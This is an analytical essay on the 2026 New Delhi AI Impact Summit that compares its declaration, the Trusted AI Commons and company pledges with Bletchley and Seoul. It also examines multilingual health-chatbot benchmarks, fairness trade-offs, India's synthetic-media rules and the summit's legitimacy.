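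The models did worse on these messages, but converting the messages into Indian scripts beforehand recovered most of the loss. One model, Qwen3, rose from 70.5 to 78.0 on a combined accuracy score out of 100, almost as high as its score on messages that people had typed in Indian scripts. The models are from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the result is good evidence for starting with how people use the models, because a tester who had never looked at the messages would have missed both the fault and an easy fix.

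The agreed answers can also be wrong for a particular place. *Beyond the Rubric* describes a trial of Myna Bolo, a chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for women in a poor community in Mumbai. The trial used 637 questions from HealthBench, a large international test, and found that answers suited to local conditions lost marks under HealthBench's scoring. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis. The disease is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a test translated from English may omit Indian patients' questions about it.

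Some newer tests are broader. *CLINIC* (2025) covers health questions in 15 languages, including Hindi, Hausa, Somali and Swahili, and checks for invented facts and disparaging content. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* presents a test of Indian languages and culture and notes that the best models already score so highly on older multilingual tests that the results reveal little.

### Samiksha and the judgement of native speakers

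Samiksha, a project of Microsoft Research India, the data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, gets its questions from likely users. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in health care, after which the team extended the method to law, finance and education. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) reports that the team first asked 14 civil society organisations what people in their communities want to know. Paid native speakers then wrote 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English. One question was how to control diabetes without taking tablets.

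Seventeen models answered, and native speakers rated the answers of 14 of them for content, language, trust and local knowledge on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.65 for Hindi and 2.61 for Indian English. Health was the weakest of the four subjects, at 2.58. Some Bengali answers assumed the user lived in Bangladesh, and recommended payment apps or cited labour laws from the wrong country.

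The Hindi result does not necessarily contradict the news test, because the two teams measured different things. In the Samiksha pilot, raters without specialist training struggled to judge whether answers were correct, so the team instead asked them whether they would trust each answer. A fluent answer with the wrong dose could therefore score full marks. Each language also had its own questions, so a higher average for Hindi does not prove that the models serve Hindi speakers better.

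The averages may also overstate how good the answers are. When raters saw two answers side by side, they called both bad in 23.8 percent of cases and both good in only 0.6 percent.

The team also tried AI models as judges, which would make such testing much cheaper. AI judges ranked GPT-5 first, though the team's own review found its answers wordy and poorly adapted to India. Human raters ranked it last when they scored answers one at a time and second when they compared answers in pairs. A company could choose whichever method ranks its product highest, which is a reason for outsiders to run the tests. Samiksha is most useful for showing whether an answer is clear and fits local life, but doctors and lawyers still have to check whether it is true.

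### Fairness and its conflicting measures

A fairness test splits the errors by group. Khullar and colleagues did this for English, for Indian languages in their own scripts and for the same languages in Roman letters, averaging the four best models:

| What the models did | English | Own script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called an emergency not urgent | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Called an emergency too vague to judge | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
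| Called a non-urgent message an emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Called a non-urgent message too vague to judge | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Which group fares worst depends on the type of error. People who wrote in their own script were most likely to have an emergency dismissed as not urgent, which is probably the most dangerous mistake. People who used Roman letters had the most false alarms. The models look almost fair if any failure to recognise an emergency counts, because they missed about a third of emergencies in every group.

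A developer cannot always fix this by making error rates equal across groups. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000 messages from a remote district, including 200 emergencies, and 1,000 from a city, including 50. In both places it flags 80 percent of emergencies and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other messages. In the district, 160 of the 240 alerts (67 percent) are real, but in the city only 40 of 135 (30 percent) are, so city nurses will learn to doubt the alerts.

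To make alerts equally dependable for each group, the developer would have to let the error rates differ. When emergencies are more common in one group than another, almost no system that makes mistakes can have both equally dependable alerts and equal error rates. Health authorities and patients have to decide which matters more, given the consequences of a missed emergency and a wasted journey.

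### One health assistant, two languages

Suppose a state health service runs an assistant called Nila, and each user asks it one question a day. The service and its numbers are invented.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a day | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 10% |
| Wrong answers a day | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of users who act on a wrong answer | 50% | 75% |
| People misled each day | 2,000 | 30,000 |

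The Hindi error rate is two and a half times the English one, but Nila misleads fifteen times as many Hindi speakers as English speakers, because more Hindi speakers use it and fewer of them have another source to check. A company that tested only in English would report an error rate of 4 percent and miss most of the harm.

The figures also show that money is better spent on reducing errors in Hindi than in English. Bringing the Hindi error rate down to 4 percent would spare 18,000 people a day from errors, while halving the English rate would spare 1,000.

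They do not show that the service should shut Nila down until it is fair. If Hindi speakers would otherwise rely on advice that is wrong 15 percent of the time, and would follow it just as readily, 45,000 of them would be misled each day without Nila. This is Ravindran's case for adding guardrails during deployment, but it holds only if someone measures the alternative advice as well as Nila's, and if the service then repairs the Hindi version.

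### Telling real content from fake

Authenticity is harder to reduce to one error rate. Platforms and AI companies have three main tools. A label shows viewers that AI made or changed something. A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound that people may not notice but software can detect. A provenance record is attached to a file and lists where the file came from and how it was edited. C2PA, an open technical standard, lets different companies' products read the same record.

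Testers can check how many labels and records survive when people share files, and whether viewers notice and understand them. Someone can crop out a label, a screenshot can omit the provenance record, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. A forger can also use software that adds none of these, so a missing mark doesn't show whether a file is genuine.

Detection software tries to identify fakes without relying on a mark, but WITNESS considers it unreliable. When fakes are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more genuine videos than fakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine videos. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine videos.

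Those mistakes matter because people also need to prove that real footage is real. WITNESS warns of the "liar's dividend", the advantage that widespread doubt gives anyone who wants to dismiss evidence of abuse as fake.

### India's rules on synthetic media

On 10 February 2026, just before the summit, India's IT ministry issued rules on synthetic media, which Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) summarises. The rules took effect on 20 February, during the summit, and extended platforms' existing duties to AI-generated content, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026).

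The rules cover sound, images and video that AI has made or altered to look real. Platforms must label this material prominently and, where possible, attach permanent metadata or an identifier that helps trace it. Routine editing and changes for accessibility are exempt. A platform that breaks the rules may lose its legal protection from liability for what users post (Pramod Kumar Singh, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, 2026).

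Platforms must also remove unlawful material within three hours of an official notice, down from 36, and deal with complaints about nudity or impersonation within two hours, down from 24, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (2026).

WITNESS welcomed the ministry's decisions to drop a draft requirement that labels cover 10 percent of an image and to introduce India's first duty to attach provenance data. But the ministry had not required an open standard or guaranteed privacy, and it still expected platforms to verify content with automated tools. WITNESS wanted AI developers to share the burden that the rules place mostly on platforms. It also feared that a three-hour deadline without safeguards would lead platforms to remove lawful posts.

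A label helps viewers judge what they see and leaves the content up, whereas an official could use a removal order against a genuine recording as easily as a fake. A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video needs fast removal, because a label would not help her much, but a satirist needs time to appeal. The rules would serve authenticity better with an open provenance standard, and with short deadlines only for intimate images and impersonation.

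In August 2026 an official told the Hindustan Times that the ministry might require platforms to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). This would give officials more power over what people see without making it easier to tell what is real.

### Small harms and a rare catastrophe

A count of daily errors can fall every year while the chance of a catastrophe rises, because the count leaves out events that have never happened. How much this matters depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If one in 10,000 of the people Nila misleads dies as a result, Nila causes about 1,170 deaths a year. A catastrophe that would kill ten million people causes more expected deaths a year if its yearly chance is above roughly one in 8,600, but nobody knows whether it is.

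Ravindran said that a conversation in the Global South should not open with, for example, an existential risk of 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. He gave no basis for the number. It also helps his case less than it seems to, because a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, or about seven years of deaths from Nila.

His side can answer that governments should weigh what their work would achieve as well as the size of each danger. Better Hindi answers would save more than 650 of Nila's users a year, and testers could confirm the lower error rate within weeks. No one can say how far a summit agreement would reduce the chance of a pandemic. This is a serious argument for devoting a good share of effort to everyday harms, but governments that relied on it alone would neglect catastrophic risks because the benefit of reducing them is hard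 to measure.

Everyday harms can also grow into large ones. Segun and colleagues report that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war in Ethiopia. Better labels and moderation in local languages might reduce that danger, but they would not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

Starting with everyday use does not have to mean ignoring rare dangers. ASTRA lists power-seeking AI systems alongside biased and unreliable ones, although Digital Watch notes that ASTRA describes such risks as hard to observe. Complaints from schools and banks will not reveal them in time, so governments that start with everyday use would still need people to test what the strongest models can do before anyone gets hurt.

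## What New Delhi adopted, compared with Bletchley and Seoul

The New Delhi Declaration neither names everyday harms in its main text nor calls for anyone to reduce them. A summit that put those harms first would presumably have done both. The summit addressed them mostly through a planned library of tests, a note for policymakers and a set of company pledges. The library and the note oblige nobody to act, and the pledges commit the companies to little.

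The declaration is about 900 words long. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Officials had settled the wording before the summit opened. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word. Nolan reports that the release slipped from Friday to late Saturday, but the text barely changed.

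### What dropped out of the text

Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found 15 for Bletchley, 14 for Seoul, six for Paris and none for New Delhi. Such a count can miss the same concern expressed in other words. But the New Delhi text contains neither "risk" nor "harm". It omits everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones, with no mention of "fairness", "bias", "rights", "privacy" or "deepfake".

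| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| References to AI safety | 15 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | Nothing |
| Unfair treatment | Fairness and bias mitigation | Nothing |
| Fake content | Deceptive content and disinformation | Nothing |
| Privacy and accountability | Both | Neither |
| Poorer countries | Help in building AI capacity | Access to AI, the main subject of the text |
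| Next steps for governments | Shared science of the dangers, risk-based policies, more summits | "Shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity |

The Bletchley declaration has more about everyday harms than the New Delhi declaration does, even though the British hosts had deliberately left those harms to other bodies. India was concerned about such harms at home, and its IT ministry issued its rules on synthetic media on the date of the draft, but none of that concern appears in the New Delhi declaration.

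Some sympathetic writers credit the text with more than it contains. The words "inclusive", "ethical" and "transparency" do not appear in it, but Singh and colleagues describe it as centred on inclusive and ethical governance, and Nolan lists ethical safeguards and transparency among its ambitions.

The declaration's headings also change one word in the names of two of the seven working groups. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments softened some provisions under outside pressure. It points out that "inclusivity" is missing, although Modi had made it a central theme of his address. Both new headings were already in the draft of 10 February.

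### The passage on "Secure and Trusted AI"

The declaration's passage on the safety group's subject is about 100 words long. The governments begin by calling "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and for AI's economic and social benefits. A robust system keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it, so robustness covers part of reliability. The governments do not mention fairness or authenticity.

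They add that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". This passage does not specify what might go wrong, whom it would hurt or who should prevent it.

The word "security" may have been a way to keep extreme risks in the text. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues say that such bodies now test models for national security dangers, including cyberattacks and biological threats. If the governments meant "security" in this sense, "potential security aspects" is their only reference to extreme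 risk.

But security in AI systems can also mean keeping hackers out of a hospital's chatbot, and governments could endorse the sentence without agreeing on which kind they meant. The Bletchley governments had already singled out cybersecurity as a special concern, so Singh and colleagues are too generous in crediting India with broadening the earlier focus on safety to include security.

### Away from harm, towards access and growth

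In the declaration, the governments therefore stopped describing harm, whether catastrophic or everyday, and wrote mainly about spreading AI. They used the word "access" seven times and wanted cheaper AI resources, wider adoption, more research infrastructure and better skills. The closest they came to acknowledging a downside was a reference to AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. They also encouraged retraining for workers, without saying that AI might eliminate jobs.

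Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* relays Amnesty International's complaint that the summit produced no enforceable measures on biometric surveillance, predictive policing or opaque algorithms in public administration. These everyday harms are already occurring, and governments are often the ones using the technology, so a declaration by governments would have been an obvious place to address them.

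Growth also dominated the business side of the summit. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) reported that the forum, which began with AI safety, had become a place for governments to strike deals with AI companies, most of them American. Companies and investors announced more than $200 billion in AI investment.

One defence of the declaration is that a short text for 90 countries cannot list every danger and the details belong in supporting documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's products, has twelve entries, including a paper on AI and child safety. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute had said that child safety was among the subjects missing from the official outcome, so his complaint fits the declaration better than it fits the full set of documents.

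This defence is only partly convincing, because the governments found room to explain what other supporting documents were for. For example, they described the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI as a way to "promote access to foundational AI resources". But they described the safety group's library only as a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, without saying what dangers the tools should detect.

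The governments also avoided promising to use any of these products. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and six times the governments "take note" of a document or project, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without endorsing it. The Bletchley Declaration was not legally binding either, but its signatories at least set out an agenda on a named danger, so people could later check whether they had followed it.

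### The Trusted AI Commons

The safety group's largest product is the Trusted AI Commons, a planned online library of tools for checking AI systems. The group first proposed it as the "AI Safety Commons", and DGA Group reports that the name changed during negotiations. *India AI Summit*, a commentary from India's Centre for Public Policy Research, describes a library of benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and guides to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Under the plan, India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and outside contributors would volunteer.

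So the group worked on unfair treatment, even though the declaration leaves it out. Suppose a ministry in Tanzania wants to buy software that ranks applications for a farm subsidy. Its officials may currently have to rely on the seller's assurances. With the Commons, they could adapt an existing fairness test to Tanzanian regions and languages and run it before signing a contract.

The framework creates no duty to comply and no liability, so if the software failed, the ministry could still buy it and the seller could still offer it elsewhere. According to the commentary, UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Britain, France, Japan and Nigeria, had endorsed the Commons by February 2026. The United States had not, although it endorsed the declaration that recognises the project's "development".

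The Commons had not opened to the public when the summit ended. Four months later, in the Singh and Ravindran interview, Ravindran said that his colleagues had begun gathering material and would announce the library soon. The OECD had agreed to highlight its contents, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had supported the idea. But he said that "we did not receive sufficient budgetary commitments" for the Commons to do development work of its own.

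Without that money, the Commons can collect existing tests but cannot commission new ones, which the people with the fewest tests need most. A library of existing Hindi benchmarks, for example, would probably have missed the problems Khullar and colleagues found with Hindi typed in Roman letters. Ravindran hopes the collection will expose such gaps and that funders will then pay to fill them.

Some of the missing tests may come from a new research network. *The Big Picture* (2026), from another consultancy, The Asia Group, reports that 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and other regions launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. Ravindran, who is involved, describes it as an unofficial product that has the Indian government's blessing but no state backing.

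The organisers moved faster on a companion project, the Global AI Impact Commons, which is a catalogue of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy. They launched it at the summit, and by June it held several case studies. An education ministry could therefore look up an AI tutor that had worked abroad before it could use the other library to learn how to test one.

### The Guidance Note on AI Governance

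The group's other main product, the Guidance Note on AI Governance, lists issues that a national AI policy should address. Singh says 22 countries endorsed it. Ravindran, who also chaired the committee that wrote India's AI guidelines, told her that the note borrows from those guidelines. It covers regulation and what he calls enablement, such as training people and providing computing power.

He acknowledged that the note is "not a framework" or a policy document, and that a country cannot simply adopt it as law. He said almost none of the countries that supported it would have done so if the group had made it prescriptive. A government that endorses the note does not have to write an AI policy, and if it does write one, it can consider an issue on the list and decide to do nothing about it.

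A checklist can still help a small ministry starting from nothing, and Ravindran reasonably argues that one rulebook would not suit every country. His claim that nobody had really produced such a guiding document before is less convincing, because the OECD's 2019 principles already included recommendations for national policies. The stronger claim for the note is that people from the Global South had much more say in it.

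His argument against prescription is also compatible with some common duties. Countries could keep their own laws and still agree, for example, that a public agency should test a system in the languages of the people who will use it. Each could choose its own test and acceptable error rate.

### What the companies promised

Of the three products, only the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments call for specific action. Thirteen companies signed, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Ravindran said two companies declined to sign, which "unfortunately sidetracked" the process, but he did not name them.

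Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced "two significant commitments" on stage and then counted to four, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). His third and fourth items repeated the second, so there are two pledges:

- **Usage data.** Companies will study how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
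- **Multilingual evaluation.** Companies will strengthen their tests of AI systems in different languages, cultures and real uses, especially in the Global South.

Reporters disagreed about how to describe these pledges. Nolan introduced them as "a pair of safety commitments", while Perrigo noted that they did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts on AI risks. Both descriptions are fair, because a test that catches wrong medical answers in Hausa is safety work in the everyday sense, but a company could keep both pledges without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

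Ravindran argues for the usage data on the grounds that governments cannot know what to worry about unless somebody measures it. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* likewise describes the data as a way to help governments gain the benefits of AI while reducing its risks. But data on what people ask AI cannot by itself show whether the answers are right.

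The two pledges would be more useful together. An official would need both usage data and an error rate to work out how many wrong answers the invented health assistant Nila gives in Hindi each day. Companies would have to publish both figures by language and subject, and accounts of the pledges mention no such requirement. To estimate the harm, the official would also need to know how many users acted on the wrong answers.

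Companies keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies" when carrying out the pledges, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. This flexibility makes sense for testing products as different as a tutor and a legal assistant. It also lets a company choose the test on which its model does best, as Samiksha's conflicting rankings of GPT-5 showed.

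### The Seoul and New Delhi pledges side by side

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Seoul commitments were meant to get companies to identify red lines and plan what they would do after crossing one. The New Delhi pledges contain no red lines.

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies at first, 20 by November 2025 | 13 companies |
| Harm addressed | Severe risks from frontier models | Poor performance in neglected languages and cultures; effects on jobs, through data |
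| Main duty | Set risk thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept within them | Publish usage findings; strengthen multilingual tests |
| Deadline | Safety framework due before the Paris summit of February 2025 | Usage findings due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027; no reported date for the tests |
| Reporting | Companies publish their frameworks and how they apply them | Companies may use existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process |
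| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None |

The main difference is what a developer must do after a bad test result. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer of the invented model Heron had to add safeguards or hold the model back. If Nila's developer signs the New Delhi pledges, improves its Hindi tests and finds the 10 percent error rate, it has done what it promised and can leave Nila running unchanged.

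The New Delhi pledges are weak even as a policy on everyday harm, and their weakness has little to do with the kind of harm they address. Companies could have promised not to offer medical advice in any language where their models' error rate exceeded a published limit. Such a limit would be easier to check than one for biological weapons, because testers can count wrong medical answers but cannot release a pathogen to measure the harm.

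Ravindran acknowledges that the organisers "kept the commitments lightweight", but thinks it was an achievement to get the major companies to commit to thinking about the Global South at all. The pledges have two advantages over Seoul's. They brought in four Indian developers, and anyone can see whether a company has published its usage findings, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has judged a severe risk correctly.

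As in Seoul, some companies were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI created its IndQA test before it signed in New Delhi. The Asia Group also reports that Anthropic is working on locally relevant evaluations with Karya, the data company behind Samiksha, and two other Indian organisations. These projects are useful, but they make it hard to tell how much the pledge has changed what companies do.

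Eight Seoul signatories still had no published safety framework nine months after the deadline, which is a reason for caution about whether companies will meet their New Delhi commitments. No company can yet have missed the New Delhi deadline for usage findings, because the Geneva summit has not taken place.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that "any commitments at all is a good sign", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Lawmakers in California and the European Union could build on the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, but a pledge to strengthen testing gives them less to build on.

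### How much of the summit dealt with safety

Ravindran's broader defence of New Delhi rests on his estimate that more than 60 percent of its events dealt with access, safety and related subjects. The written notes that accompany the interview give the subjects as "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". Replacing "access" with "trust" makes a loose estimate about several topics read like a finding about safety.

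DGA Group puts the programme at more than 500 sessions, so 60 percent would be over 300. Ravindran would be right that the press had missed the story if 250 of those dealt with preventing harm, but the critics would be right if 30 did and the rest were about cheap computing power and research partnerships. His estimate fits either case, so someone would have to sort the sessions by subject, and count those about access separately, to settle the matter.

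He groups the subjects this way because, in his view, access and collaboration help countries develop and deploy AI safely. A health ministry that runs a model on its own computers can indeed inspect it more closely than one that rents a service from abroad. But access also lets people use untested systems, so a session on access counts as safety work only if the speakers addressed that problem.

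Other evidence supports part of his case. DGA Group reports that participants in New Delhi often discussed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at side events, but that these subjects were largely absent from the public discussions among political and industry leaders.

He also claimed that much of what the summit produced was about safety and trust, which can be checked more roughly against IndiaAI's list of twelve outcomes. Judging by their titles, the Trusted AI Commons framework and the child safety paper are clearly about safety and trust. On a generous reading, the Guidance Note and the company commitments are too, which makes four of the twelve. The other eight are the declaration itself and papers on climate, inclusion, the diffusion of AI, skills, efficient AI, human flourishing and scientific research.

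## Whether the broader agenda gave the summits more legitimacy

The New Delhi Declaration committed governments to little, but more of them endorsed it than any earlier summit text. Supporters of the broader agenda count that as a success in itself. Singh and colleagues think it confirms that a country in the Global South can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology and win wide agreement to them. By contrast, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, that such wide endorsement, "especially from the US", showed that the agenda had the AI industry's approval.

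### Three sources of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the standing that makes a forum's decisions worth accepting. Scholars of the European Union have long asked where it comes from, because the EU makes decisions far from the people who live with them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, where people may accept a decision because they had a say in it, from output legitimacy, where they may accept it because it solves their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the process in between and depends on whether officials work openly, answer for what they do and listen to outsiders.

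A town that builds a flood wall can have any one of these without the others. Every household might vote on the plan before the council awards the contract in secret. An open and careful process can still produce a wall that leaks. Residents nobody consulted may come to accept the wall after it holds through two wet winters.

The summits can likewise gain legitimacy in one respect and lose it in another. New Delhi did best on participation, though not as well as the number of signatures suggests.

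### Counting the signatures

| Summit text | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 57 countries |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |

The Indian government said it had delayed the declaration by a day to collect as many signatures as possible. On 21 February the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsers (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three days later. India's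 Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92 endorsers, including the two organisations. Singh and colleagues count the organisations twice by giving the total as 92 countries plus the two organisations.

The number of signatories rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi partly because more countries were invited. Britain invited too few countries to collect 90 signatures. Delegations from more than 100 countries came to New Delhi, and most of their governments signed. The increase doesn't show that 60 more countries preferred India's agenda to Britain's, because the additional countries were never asked to sign the Bletchley text.

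### The countries outside every initiative

India was responding to a real gap in participation. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN system, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

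The advisers objected to this on grounds of both input and results. They argued that people should have a say in how governments manage a technology that affects them. They also argued that rules with gaps work badly, because companies and countries can compete by lowering their standards, and an AI incident may cross several borders before anyone responds.

Comparing the advisers' regional totals with the Indian ministry's list gives the minimum number of newcomers. For example, only six African countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, so at least six of the 12 African endorsers in New Delhi were new.

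| UN regional group | Countries | Outside all seven initiatives in 2024 | Endorsed in New Delhi | Newcomers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 24 | 14 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 90 | 25 |

New Delhi therefore brought in at least 25 of the 118 countries, or about a fifth. The inclusion of these countries, which Bletchley and Seoul had left out, is the best evidence that the wider summit gained input legitimacy.

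The summit promised to give the Global South a voice, but in the same table, 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the declaration, compared with 25 of the 29 in the Western group. South Africa did not sign, and neither did Nigeria, although it had signed at Bletchley and had endorsed the Trusted AI Commons.

Deshmukh and colleagues warned a month before the summit against treating the Global South as a single political actor. Rwanda and Nigeria compete with India for the same technology investment, and India sells its own software platforms to other poorer countries. An Indian host may understand those countries' problems better than a British one, but it can't simply speak for them.

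The UN's figure also has limits. The advisers left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, through which the 118 countries had some voice on AI. They counted a country as involved if it had endorsed a document, which is a limited form of involvement. Scharpf's idea of input concerns citizens, and Cuba's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration, for instance, is poor evidence of what Cubans want from AI.

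### Why two governments refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi

The United States and Britain both declined to endorse the Paris statement, for largely different reasons. The British government found the text unclear on global governance and wanted more in it about dangers to national security. Vice President J.D. Vance, whose speech set out the American position, objected to European regulation and wanted summits to focus on AI's opportunities and less on its dangers.

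Both governments signed a year later. The broader agenda alone cannot explain this, because Paris had one too. The texts differed more than the agendas did. The Paris statement dealt with human rights and inclusivity, while the New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "rights" or "inclusive".

Those omissions probably made it easier for the Americans to sign. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he listed climate and equity among the "risk-focused obsessions" that he said become excuses for bureaucratic control. His speech shows which subjects would have caused trouble, but it does not prove that the organisers removed anything to please him.

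In the same speech he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He advised other countries not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that gave up national self-determination. Everything in the declaration is voluntary, so it takes away no country's self-determination. That also seems to make it symbolic, but the United States signed it anyway.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reads the US signature more favourably, suggesting that it may show some openness to voluntary cooperation from a government that has withdrawn from several international organisations. That is possible. But the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement of the same text as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The US and the EU had endorsed the same declaration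 but did not agree on whether it concerned AI governance at all.

Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain. The New Delhi text is no clearer than the Paris text about global governance, and the closest it comes to mentioning national security is the phrase "potential security aspects". If Britain refused in Paris for the reasons it gave, it should have refused in New Delhi as well. Perhaps it saw no point in refusing once the Americans had signed.

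American participation still has some value because American companies build most frontier models. Kratsios made his own case for a wider summit, arguing that a focus on speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". But he was in New Delhi to promote exports of American chips and models, and developing countries can take part in the AI economy as customers without having a say over the products.

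### Who wrote the declaration and who got a hearing

Governments had settled the declaration, the summit's main text, before the summit opened on 16 February, so the people who attended had no chance to influence it. A Council of the EU draft dated 10 February shows this. The Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) followed three days later with the text for endorsement. The Council marked both documents for limited circulation.

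Diplomats usually negotiate without public debate, and the Bletchley text was also written that way. India did spread some of the work more widely by making Brazil, another large developing country, a co-chair of the safety working group. But only governments and international organisations could join that group, so trade unions and patients' associations could only lobby its members.

Researchers from poorer countries organised themselves outside the official process. Transformer reported before the summit that Rachel Adams would launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety in New Delhi with the Digital Futures Lab, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corp. This appears to be the network of 15 institutions that began work during the summit as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Over several years the network could give its members shared research to bring to negotiations,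 though in February it had no formal role in them.

### The letter of 2023 as a test

The open letter to Rishi Sunak before Bletchley is a useful standard for judging New Delhi because its signatories wanted a broader summit. Cantwell-Corn records that they included the American and British trade union federations, Amnesty International and Privacy International. They objected to the agenda and also wanted the communities most exposed to AI's present harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

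New Delhi partly met the complaint about the agenda, at least in its working groups and side events, but did much less to give those communities a say. Deshmukh and her co-authors expected this in January 2026, when they described the summits' organisation as opaque and their channels for public participation as "often box-checking". They noted that earlier hosts had reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and companies, with very few civil society groups present.

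The Indian organisers could point out that they had opened the summit to the public. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, and Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000. Either figure is thousands of times the attendance at Bletchley, and many young Indian engineers heard speakers they would otherwise never have seen.

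On the day the leaders spoke, however, the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons. Perrigo reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic addressed a hall more than half empty, and that some delegates missed their own panels because of the queues. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told him she was still waiting for discussions of lost jobs and AI's effect on artists.

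Jeni Tennison compared the summits in Deccan Herald. She runs Connected by Data, one of the three groups that coordinated the 2023 letter, so she had no obvious reason to praise Bletchley. She wrote that New Delhi's organisers had put women on panels at the last minute as a token of diversity, and that the main day's programme left no time for dialogue or dissent. She called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", but now thinks it came closest to securing concrete government commitments that would place real requirements on technology companies, and to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. Few civil society groups got in, but she could see their influence in the chair's summary.

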